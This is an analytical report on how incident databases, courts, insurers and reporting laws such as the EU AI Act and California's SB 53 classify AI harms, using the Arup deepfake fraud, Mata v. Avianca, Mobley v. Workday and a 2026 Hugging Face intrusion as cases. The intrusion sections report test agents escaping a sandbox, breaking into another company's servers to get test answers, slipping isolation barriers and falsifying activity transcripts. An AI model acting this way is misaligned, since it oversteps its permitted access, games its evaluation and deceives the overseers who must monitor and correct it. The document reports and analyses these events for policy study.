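In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, seemingly from the company's chief financial officer in the UK, about a "confidential transaction". Dezeen reports that the employee then joined a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. The transfers totaled HK$200 million ($25.6 million), according to Fortune (2024).

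The AI Incident Database's *Incident 634* lists "Scammers" as the deployers of the AI system and both Arup and the employee as victims. Its MIT label is "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", which is clearly right. Strangely, the causal labels give AI as the main cause and the outcome as intentional, even though the same page identifies the people who used the AI. Someone searching the database for alignment failures might well filter for AI systems that did harm intentionally, and the results would include this case, in which the software did what the criminals wanted.

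The record's date, 2 February 2024, is also slightly late. Hong Kong police described the fraud to the press that Friday, but Arup had already reported the crime in January. According to an editor's note, the database includes reports that mention the fraud only in passing, because journalists now use it as shorthand for the dangers of deepfakes. The total of 30 reports therefore reflects the case's fame more than the amount of evidence about it.

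The OECD again has several records. The first, *AI Deepfake CFO Scam Nets HK$200 Million* (2024), correctly lists economic or property harm. But its machine-written explanation refers to non-consensual images, extortion and cyberstalking, none of which was involved in the fraud. The record also assigns the event to financial and insurance services. Police had not yet named Arup, so the system may have taken the industry from the employee's job.

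One record covers only this fraud. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Cause Financial Fraud, Misinformation, and Exploitation Globally* (2024) groups it with election misinformation and sexual deepfakes of minors. OECD's *Deepfake video call leads to $25M fraud* (2024) presents it as one example of the growth in such scams. A fourth record, OECD's *AI Deepfakes Fuel Corporate Fraud and Political Misinformation* (2024), describes a $25 million fraud that is almost certainly the same one. Its summary reports the loss as fact, but its explanation concludes that "no AI incident (actual harm) is reported", apparently because the source article was about a proposed law.

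In law the event is a fraud by unidentified people. A prosecutor would have to prove that they deceived the employee to get the money, and the proof would be much the same if they had used actors in disguise instead of deepfakes. The AIID's record lists the developers of the deepfake tools only as "Deepfake technology developers", without naming them. If the case ever reaches a court, a researcher looking for AI disputes would find the judgment only if the judge mentioned the technology.

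Insurers would probably classify the Arup deepfake fraud as a crime loss. Laux and colleagues place it under adversarial exploitation and expect cyber and crime policies to keep covering deepfake fraud as they cover other deception. A cyber claim would be weak because cyber policies usually require a security failure, and Arup said nobody had compromised its internal systems. A crime policy would fit better, but the employee sent the money voluntarily. Many policies cover voluntary transfers only under a separate section on social engineering (tricking people into handing over money or access), usually with a limit far below $25 million.

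Insurance that names deepfakes would not necessarily cover the main loss. Leung and colleagues distinguish the cost of responding to a fake video of an executive, which a dedicated deepfake endorsement may cover, from the money the employee transferred, for which coverage still depends on the crime policy's wording. Coalition announced its deepfake endorsement in December 2025, too late for Arup. With such an endorsement, a company in Arup's position might recover what it spent on investigators but not the stolen $25.6 million.

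The payout could depend more on how many losses the transfers count as than on the technology used. If a policy paid up to $1 million for each social engineering loss, the 15 transfers, which averaged about $1.7 million, could bring in up to $15 million as separate losses but $1 million as a single loss. The lower figure is more likely because crime policies commonly treat a series of connected acts by the same people as one loss.

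### Mata v. Avianca and later fabricated citations

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. The case moved from state to federal court because the injury happened on an international flight. Reed Smith's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* explains that Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to practise in the federal court. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, therefore became the lawyer of record while Schwartz kept writing the briefs. Schwartz did his research with ChatGPT, and one brief cited at least six cases that did not exist. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the lawyers hadn't realised that the chatbot had made up the cases.

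Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 fine on 22 June 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*. He sanctioned the law firm as well as the two lawyers (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Fails, What's Next?*). A sanction is a penalty for misconduct in a case, so nobody had to sue the lawyers for it. The judge awarded no damages to a victim, so a survey of damages awards for AI errors would miss this case, the best-known one about a chatbot's mistakes.

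Incident 541 in the AI Incident Database has 58 reports, almost twice as many as the Arup fraud. Its MIT label is "False or misleading information", with AI as the cause and the outcome as unintentional. The record gives the incident date as 4 May 2023, when Judge Castel ordered the lawyers to explain themselves, but they had filed the brief with the invented citations on 1 March. Under the database's rules, an invented citation becomes an incident when a lawyer files it, so 1 March would be the better date.

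The record lists Schwartz and LoDuca both as deployers of the AI system and as people it harmed, and it lists Mata as the third victim. Mata's inclusion is doubtful, because Castel dismissed his injury case for being filed too late under the treaty that governs international flights. He would probably have lost without the AI, so his loss shouldn't count under the AIID's own test. Avianca has a better claim to be a victim, since its lawyers spent time searching for cases that nobody could find, but the record doesn't list it. The OECD's definition would cover the event if the fine or the airline's wasted legal costs counted as harm to property.

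Many lawyers have since made the same mistake. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, runs the best-known tracker of such filings, the AI Hallucination Cases database, which had passed 500 cases worldwide by November 2025. Charlotin includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that somebody relied on invented material. Yu and Hutson's 217 federal opinions on AI in legal proceedings only partly overlap with these cases.

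Neither total shows how many incidents the AIID should have. If a second lawyer used ChatGPT in the same way, the editors could treat the filing as a variant of Incident 541. If they applied that rule strictly, they would record hundreds of court decisions as one incident with many variants. They would normally create a new record for a lawyer who used a different chatbot, even though a judge would see no difference.

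Popchanovska and colleagues cite research in which general-purpose models invented answers to between 58 and 88 per cent of verifiable questions about US federal cases, and AI research tools from two legal publishers did so in more than 17 per cent of queries. These rates come from old models and are a poor guide to current ones.

Leung and colleagues report that some insurers nevertheless cite the range of 58 to 88 per cent in new exclusions in professional policies for architects and engineers. The exclusions apply to AI-generated drawings, specifications and code. The range measures how often an old chatbot invented court cases, so it is poor evidence of how often a current design tool gets a load calculation wrong.

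A case like Mata's would fall under lawyers' professional liability insurance, a form of E&O. Such policies commonly exclude fines and penalties, so the firm probably had to pay the $5,000 itself. They cover claims by clients, but to win one Mata would have had to show that the injury case would have succeeded with an honest brief. Leung and colleagues use invented citations as an example of a loss that AI policies may expressly cover and ordinary professional policies cover only silently, if at all.

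CyberCube's closest example is Deloitte Australia, which it lists under output generation failure. GPT-4o invented citations, experts and a legal quotation in a report that cost the Australian government about A$440,000, and Deloitte refunded part of the fee. The refund was far larger than the fine in Mata's case, but professional policies often exclude refunded fees too. Two of the best-known cases of fabricated sources may therefore have cost insurers little or nothing.

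### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its software, which employers use to screen job applicants, discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies the allegations.

The main legal difficulty was that Workday was not the employer considering Mobley. US employment discrimination laws apply to employers, their agents and employment agencies. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be an agent, because its customers had plausibly handed over their usual job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others.

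According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), the court worried that a ruling for Workday would let employers delegate every hiring and firing decision to outside software, leaving applicants little recourse if the software discriminated. Because the court accepted the agency theory, it didn't need to decide whether Workday was also an indirect employer.

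In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which other people with similar claims can choose to join. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* shows that Workday tried and failed to narrow the group that July. *How AI Bias Locked Out Millions of Job Seekers*, a case study that strongly favours the plaintiffs, cites a figure from Workday's own filings of 1.1 billion applications rejected since 24 September 2020, and infers that hundreds of millions of people could be eligible.

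The figure of 1.1 billion counts applications, and one person can easily send a hundred. It also includes applications from people under 40, whom the age claims don't cover, and from people who lacked a required qualification. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejections were discriminatory, and the number could in principle be zero. The figure therefore indicates the potential reach of a biased screening tool and can't be used to estimate how many people this one affected.

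The AI Incident Database has one record of the case, *Incident 489*. It contains one article, which The Register published in the week of the filing, and nothing about the later rulings. Its MIT labels classify it as "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", with AI as the cause and an unintentional outcome. Its main date is 3 June 2019, but CSET's labels put the event in February 2023, when Mobley sued, and mark that date as not estimated. The record lists Mobley and three groups of unknown size as victims: applicants with disabilities, applicants over 40 and African American applicants.

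The record also names Workday as both developer and deployer, but its title alleges that Workday's tools "Enabled Employers to Discriminate", which would make the employers the deployers. The record is therefore inconsistent about who made the decisions, which is one of the main disputes in the lawsuit.

The dates of the OECD's records follow the litigation. OECD's *Workday Faces Lawsuits Over AI-Powered Discriminatory Hiring Practices* (2025) dates from May 2025, when the collective action received provisional approval. OECD's *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Discrimination* (2025) followed in August, and OECD's *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Discrimination in Job Screening* (2026) in June 2026, after another ruling. A chart of hiring bias based on these records would show two incidents in 2025 and one in 2026, while the AIID's chart would show one in 2019.

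CyberCube lists the case under automated decision failure, which requires the AI to make the decision, not just advise. The OECD's August summary is unclear on whether it did, describing an "applicant-recommendation system" and, in the next sentence, automatic rejections. The theory that Workday acted as an agent depends on the same facts. If the evidence showed that recruiters read the recommendations and made their own decisions, the case would belong in CyberCube's family for bad output, and Workday would have a stronger defence in court.

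Employment practices insurance, the obvious cover for a rejected applicant's claim, normally protects the employer that rejected the applicant. Workday would need a policy that covers claims by other companies' applicants, or a technology E&O policy that doesn't exclude discrimination. Leung and colleagues report that insurers now ask for documented controls on bias before they sell employment cover. They consider bias insurable, but question whether insurers can estimate the losses and whether the losses are independent of each other. In the Workday case, losses could be linked because one vendor's software screens applicants for many employers.

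The insurer might count a single claim no matter how many people join the collective action, because employment and E&O policies tend to treat later, related claims as part of the first. Mobley sued in February 2023, so a policy from around then might have to cover the whole action within one set of limits. An employer sued separately over the same software would turn to its own policy.

### The four events side by side

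The insurance rows in this table are inferences from common policy wording. CyberCube does not list Mata's case, so its classification under that scheme is inferred from the Deloitte example.

| | Garcia | Arup | Mata | Mobley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID record (reports) | 826 (38), and part of 951 | 634 (30) | 541 (58) | 489 (1) |
| What the AIID's date marks | The death | The police announcement | The judge's order | Unclear: June 2019, or February 2023 in CSET's labels |
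| MIT label | Overreliance and unsafe use | Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | False or misleading information | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation |
| MIT cause and intent | AI, unintentional | AI, intentional | AI, unintentional | AI, unintentional |
| OECD monitor | At least four records | Probably four records | Would qualify if the costs count as property harm | At least three records |
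| Legal category | Wrongful death, negligence, product liability and unfair practices | Fraud | Sanctions for misconduct in court | Employment discrimination |
| Legal outcome | Settled in January 2026 | No public judgment | $5,000 fine | Pending |
| CyberCube family | Output generation failure | Adversarial exploitation | Output generation failure | Automated decision failure |
| Likeliest policy | General liability | Crime | Lawyers' professional liability | Employment practices or technology E&O |
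| Likely insurance count | One occurrence | One loss | None, unless a client sued | One claim |
| Published sum | None | $25.6 million stolen | $5,000 | None |

Severity is the hardest row to fill in. The AIID's pages show MIT's labels for each event but no severity scores. The MIT AI Risk Repository publishes those scores in a separate tracker, along with the model's confidence in each classification. The OECD's December 2024 record of Setzer's death has a "Severity" field, but the entry is "AI incident", which distinguishes harm from hazard without ranking how serious the harm was. Money is no better as a common scale, because ranking the events by published sums would put Arup first and Mata second and leave out a child's death.

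Much of the disagreement comes from whether a scheme treats AI as the cause of the harm or as a tool. MIT's classifier labels AI as the main cause in all four cases, so that label doesn't distinguish a chatbot's own output from a criminal's use of a deepfake. The police and a crime insurer treat the deepfake as only the means of deception, while an insurer with a broadly worded AI exclusion has a reason to argue that AI caused the loss.

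The schemes also differ in whether they assign fault to a system or to a person or company. The AIID links the invented citations to OpenAI as developer, but the judge punished only the lawyers and their firm. A ranking of developers by incident count would therefore count the case against OpenAI, which was not a party to it. In the Workday case, the legal argument is about which company made the decision, which a label for biased output does not record. A researcher who wants to fix AI systems needs to know which system was at fault, while an insurer needs to know which person or company was at fault to decide whose policy pays.

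Harm to one person can also appear in more records than harm to many. Setzer's death appears in at least six records across the two databases. The Workday lawsuit, which could involve hundreds of millions of people, appears in at least four. The AIID has 38 reports on Setzer's death and one on the lawsuit. Journalists can tell the story of a single death, and each new development in the case brings more coverage. Rejected applicants rarely know what happened to their applications, and most will never make the news.

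Finally, some schemes accept an allegation where others require a finding. The AIID marks its claims as alleged, but CSET's annotators still answered "yes" when asked whether a certain kind of intangible harm had occurred in the Workday case, based on one article about a new complaint. The OECD's models went further in the Garcia records, where one of their explanations is that the lawsuit and Judge Conway's ruling "confirm the AI system's role in the harm". Neither does, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The June 2026 record on Workday contains a similar mistake, that a judge "largely upheld claims that the AI system violated anti-discrimination laws", when the ruling meant that Workday had to face the lawsuit.

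A court made findings about what had happened only in Mata's case, and those were about the lawyers' conduct. An allegation can oblige a liability insurer to pay for a defence, but the insurer pays damages only after a judgment or a settlement. Garcia's and Mobley's lawsuits may already have cost insurers a lot in legal fees, although no court has found that either AI system harmed anyone.

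## Reporting laws and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Reporting laws require companies to tell a government about certain events, even if no journalist has noticed and no victim has sued. Lawmakers decide in advance which events qualify by defining "incident" in the law. California's definition is so narrow that it would have excluded all four events above, even if the law had been in force at the time. A single death counts only if it resulted from a loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The $25.6 million stolen from Arup was about a fortieth of the law's financial threshold.

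### The EU's serious incidents

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition excludes near misses, but it could cover a death linked to a chatbot or a hiring tool's unlawful rejection of older applicants.

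Article 73 of the Act sets reporting deadlines for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software. Sidhu and colleagues list two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for anything else. The EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Article 55, which already applies, requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report relevant information about serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay", but sets no fixed number of days.

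Article 55 relies on a definition of "serious incident" that lawmakers wrote for AI systems rather than models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act originally regulated only AI systems with a specific purpose. Lawmakers added rules for models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 but didn't adapt the definition. A model is essentially a set of weights, and a system is the product or tool that somebody builds around it. A model under test in a laboratory may not belong to any product yet.

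### California's critical safety incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident".

| Kind of incident | Harm required | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury | None |
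| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The harm must fit the law's definition of a catastrophic risk |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | None |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None | It must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

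Only deception can be reportable before anyone has suffered harm. LawAI describes the other three kinds as requiring physical harm, which is slightly too strong, because a billion-dollar loss of property could qualify even if nobody is hurt. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards that billion dollars, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly.

Under the statutory text published by Counsel Stack, a developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must instead alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very brief. LawAI lists the required contents as the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description.

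New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Both use California's definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). An earlier version of the New York law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. New York will give developers 72 hours to report (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The two laws will therefore change who receives a report and how quickly, but they won't widen the range of events developers must report.

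### What happened at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that two of its own models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. Staff had turned off the safety filters that block such activity in OpenAI's public products and had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access.

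The agents escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to get the answers to the test. Nobody appears to have told them to do this. It was an alignment failure, even though the agents were working towards a goal OpenAI had given them.

According to LawAI, there were roughly 1,200 agents, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents got around barriers meant to isolate them from each other, and some falsified transcripts of their activity. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

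### Why SB 53 did not cover it

In everyday language this was a loss of control, but it wasn't reportable as one because nobody died or suffered a bodily injury. For the same reason, the rule on model weights didn't apply, and the agents were looking for test answers, not weights. Even if they had copied OpenAI's most advanced model onto the open internet, that rule would not have required a report until somebody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited, so it doesn't meet the billion-dollar threshold either.

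That leaves deception, which has three conditions. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because public accounts did not establish whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The falsified transcripts make deception much more likely, but a finding of deception would still require showing that the agents used them to get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring.

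The second condition is probably met. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills on set tasks in a controlled environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, not to elicit an attack on a real company.

They considered the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the harm it could do, and an intrusion that injured nobody falls far short of 50 deaths. But the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses include autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade human control, and a real intrusion by hundreds of agents seems better evidence of those dangers than a test score. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the intrusion met the condition, and the developer, which decides first, has an interest in concluding that it does not have to report.

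It is also uncertain whether the unreleased model was a "frontier model", which SB 53 defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. LawAI notes that public data is not enough to tell. This may not matter if GPT-5.6 Sol passed the threshold, since Sol's agents were also involved.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state has said the event did not meet the reporting threshold. No court appears to have considered the question.

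The public probably lost little information because of the narrow definition in this case. OpenAI announced its role within a week of Hugging Face's disclosure and later published a detailed technical report, which is far more than SB 53 requires. The definition matters more when agents escape without breaking into anyone else's systems, because there is no outside victim to report the incident.

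Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the definition is circular. A developer may need to investigate to tell whether a model deceived it or whether catastrophic risk has increased, but governments want incident reports partly to find out these things. LawAI would instead rely on observable events, such as a model bypassing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not harm followed. The Hugging Face intrusion would have qualified on both grounds.

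### Who wants a stronger law

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted SB 1047.

But SB 1047 might not have covered the intrusion either. It would have required a report when a model acted autonomously without a user's request, but only if the incident "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have raised much the same doubt about whether the intrusion met that condition.

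In August, OpenAI also called for a stronger law, arguing that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It asked the state to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, including for break-ins to computer systems, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before.

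OpenAI has something to gain from this proposal. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, says competitors may lack the systems and resources to absorb the cost of such safeguards. The proposal could still be sound, but its two parts are worth considering separately, because a duty to report an escape costs a small company very little, while continuous monitoring of every training run could cost a lot.

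*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends the approach that California, New York and Illinois have taken. Bailey argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. His argument counts against detailed security requirements of the kind OpenAI proposed, but only weakly against a wider definition of an incident, since reporting is a form of transparency.

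Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also see SB 53 as a first step, but their Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify*, urges California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Newsom has since moved towards Wiener's position. In September he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he asked them to consider, among other things, a definition of critical safety incidents that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The resulting recommendations, which are not yet law, include wider incident reporting, mandatory outside testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*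 (2026).

### Why OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the European AI Office, although it is unclear whether it was required to. LawAI finds that only one of the EU's four kinds of harm might apply. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public evidence of a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The kind that might apply is serious harm to property, but "property" in this definition appears to mean physical objects.

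The OECD's definition of an AI incident has a very similar list of harms, but it counts a company's financial losses as harm to property. The cost of cleaning up after a break-in would therefore be enough to meet the OECD's definition, but might not be enough to meet the EU's.

The European Commission has tried to close this gap through interpretation. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and give cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration" as examples. Self-exfiltration can include a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI has signed, requires a report if a model's involvement leads, even indirectly, to such a breach. Neither document binds the courts, but LawAI finds the interpretation convincing because reporting is meant to tell regulators about risks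 that only the companies can see.

Another difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model that did most of the damage. It did release GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents broke into Hugging Face. LawAI concludes that Sol was the more natural reason for a report and that the report then had to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had done the same thing without Sol, the Act might not have applied.

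In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about this attack, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. It may therefore have told the AI Office about only one of the three attacks, counting the Hugging Face intrusion. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference in reporting.

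### One intrusion, several other names

California's position that there was no reportable incident is compatible with several much more serious descriptions of the same events. OpenAI's agents escaped its control. They broke into another company's computers, which is a matter for hacking law and cyber insurance. OpenAI had also assured the public that it tested its models safely, and the state's attorney general now calls that assurance a misleading business practice. The descriptions differ because SB 53 depends mainly on who was hurt, hacking law on who gained access, and consumer law on what the company had promised.

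The intrusion would easily qualify for the AI Incident Database, since it was a specific, documented event in which AI agents harmed another company. It would probably count as one incident despite the 700 agents. The RubyGems attack could be recorded as a variant of that incident or as a separate one, depending on whether it involved the same models and similar harm.

The OECD's monitor could easily split the event into separate records, because its clusters close after four days and OpenAI's announcement came five days after Hugging Face's. Unless the monitor's later check merged them, one record would describe an attack by an unidentified AI agent and another an OpenAI test that went wrong. News of a lawsuit in November could then produce a third record.

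MIT's causal labels would also be hard to apply, because they depend on whether an outcome came before or after deployment. One of the models was unreleased, and the other went on sale partway through.

### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, the deadline for the recommendations that Newsom had ordered. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the suit relies on two state laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices, and the public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers the community. Neither claim requires Bonta to prove a death, an injury or a billion dollars in damage.

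In the complaint, the Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests, but in the weeks before the attack ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the testing environment. A court could decide this part of the case by comparing OpenAI's promises with its practices. As in the lawsuits over exaggerated claims about AI products, it might not need to find out why the agents behaved as they did.

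Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that it was a story about rogue AI. He says OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI had called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident". A company's legal position is much weaker if it should have expected what happened. Calling the attack foreseeable also moves attention from the models' behaviour to the managers' decisions. Both can be at fault, and a researcher who read only the legal claims could easily miss that the case involved an alignment failure.

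In the complaint, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". He says the company then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

The figure of 80 is an allegation about what OpenAI told the state, and the passage containing it does not define a loss of control. The 80 are presumably events rather than agents, since the Hugging Face attack alone involved about 700 agents. They may include both brief escapes that affected nobody and serious incidents. For any that hurt nobody, SB 53 would have required a report only if a model's deception met all the law's conditions.

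OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In the statement, quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he pointed to OpenAI's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He said the company had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. He neither confirmed nor disputed the figure of 80 in the quoted remarks.

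The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to Boone, it also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices at issue. The total penalty depends heavily on what counts as one violation, which a court would have to decide. For illustration, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000 if each of 80 losses of control were one violation, and $5 billion if each of a million customers who received a misleading promise were one.

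SB 53 might still matter even though the intrusion was not a reportable incident. *Frontier AI regulations*, a guide by the AI evaluation organisation METR, says the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. If those policies were also commitments in its published framework, the state could have a claim under SB 53 without proving that a critical safety incident took place.

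Pennsylvania's Attorney General has also joined a coalition that accuses OpenAI of failing to test and deploy its technology responsibly. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that the company "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI released Sol that month, but the experimental model was still internal. The EU's reporting duty could depend on this difference.

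The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, is a less certain route. LawAI thinks prosecutors have a reasonable argument for using it against developers in cases like this, but sees difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility. OpenAI's staff deliberately ran the test and removed the safety filters, but they apparently did not mean anyone to enter Hugging Face's systems. The Ninth Circuit has ruled that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing", so a prosecutor would have to find a person who intended it. LawAI wants Congress to amend the law to clearly cover developers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through AI agents.

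### Which insurance policies might respond

CyberCube classifies the intrusion as an automated decision failure, which fits its definition because the agents acted themselves instead of advising a person to act. The label does not show which insurer would pay. Neither company's policies appear to be public, so the rest of this analysis is inferred from common policy wording.

Hugging Face would probably claim on its cyber policy, because the intruders used stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, much as human hackers might have. The policy could pay for investigators, repairs and lost income above the deductible. The insurer could then try to recover the money from OpenAI.

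If Hugging Face or its insurer sued, OpenAI would have a harder time finding cover. General liability policies normally cover damage to tangible property and often exclude data, so they probably wouldn't cover the claim even without one of the new AI exclusions. An E&O insurer could argue that an internal test is not a service to anyone. OpenAI's cyber policy might cover its liability to outsiders for a security failure, although the usual wording is meant for an attacker getting into a company's network, not the company's own software getting out. A policy like ElevenLabs', which covers "unauthorized actions" by AI agents, best matches what happened, but it might apply only to products that customers use.

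OpenAI might claim for Bonta's lawsuit under its directors and officers policy, if that policy also covers claims against the company itself. The policy could pay for lawyers but would probably exclude civil penalties and any profits that a court ordered OpenAI to give up. If Bonta proves his central allegation, that OpenAI should have expected the attack, insurers could use the same evidence to argue that the attack was not an accident and so isn't covered by any policy that requires one. Meta's insurers successfully made a similar argument about its platforms.

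## How the mismatch distorts frequency estimates

Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* counts 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. It gives an average of 326 incidents a month for the OECD's monitor in the six months to January 2026, or about 3,900 a year. The OECD rate is roughly eleven times the AIID's 2025 count, although both databases are meant to record harm done by AI systems around the world.

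The AIID's totals for past years keep growing because its editors date most records by when the event happened, not when they added the record. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 108 records added between November 2025 and January 2026, and the next *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers another 109 from the following three months. At least 15 of these 217 records describe events from 2024, equal to about 6 per cent of that year's published total, and some were added 16 months after the year ended. Stanford HAI prefers the AIID partly for its "stable incident records", but warns in a footnote that the totals for earlier years change.

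The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is growing much faster than the AIID. It listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards on 14 September 2026 and about 19,565 on 2 December, which is about 25 new records a day, though some may be older events that the OECD has relabelled. The AIID's pace was almost identical in the two periods that Atherton covers, at about 36 a month. Because AI use was booming, that flat pace seems to reflect how much a small team can edit more than how much harm AI does.

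The OECD also notes that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news", even though their number has risen. If the monitor finds 50 incidents among 1,000 AI news events in one month and 75 among 2,000 a year later, the count has grown by half but the share has fallen from 5 per cent to 3.75 per cent. The share falls whenever journalists write more about AI companies' profits, so it is no better than the count as a measure of danger. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, so a theme's share can fall even as its incidents increase.

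### Where the elevenfold gap comes from

HAI's query to the OECD's monitor excludes hazards, so they don't explain the gap. Including them would widen it. When Mengesha and colleagues checked the monitor in the first half of 2026, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so counting both as incidents would have made the total 58 per cent too high. Many hazards are only warnings. Six of the nine entries dated 2 December 2026 are hazards, and one of them, with the harm type "Physical (death)", records Elon Musk's opinion that AI could lead to human extinction.

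Some of the difference arises because the definitions differ, for instance in how they treat copyright in training data. More of it comes from the sources, because the OECD's software scans news in many languages every day, while HAI describes the AIID's coverage as skewed towards English-language media and highly visible incidents.

The counting unit may affect frequency estimates most. Mengesha and colleagues also ran their search for chatbots and self-harm on the OECD's monitor, which returned 77 records for 2025, compared with 12 in the AIID. After they removed duplicates and composite stories from the 77, three individual cases remained, compared with six in the AIID.

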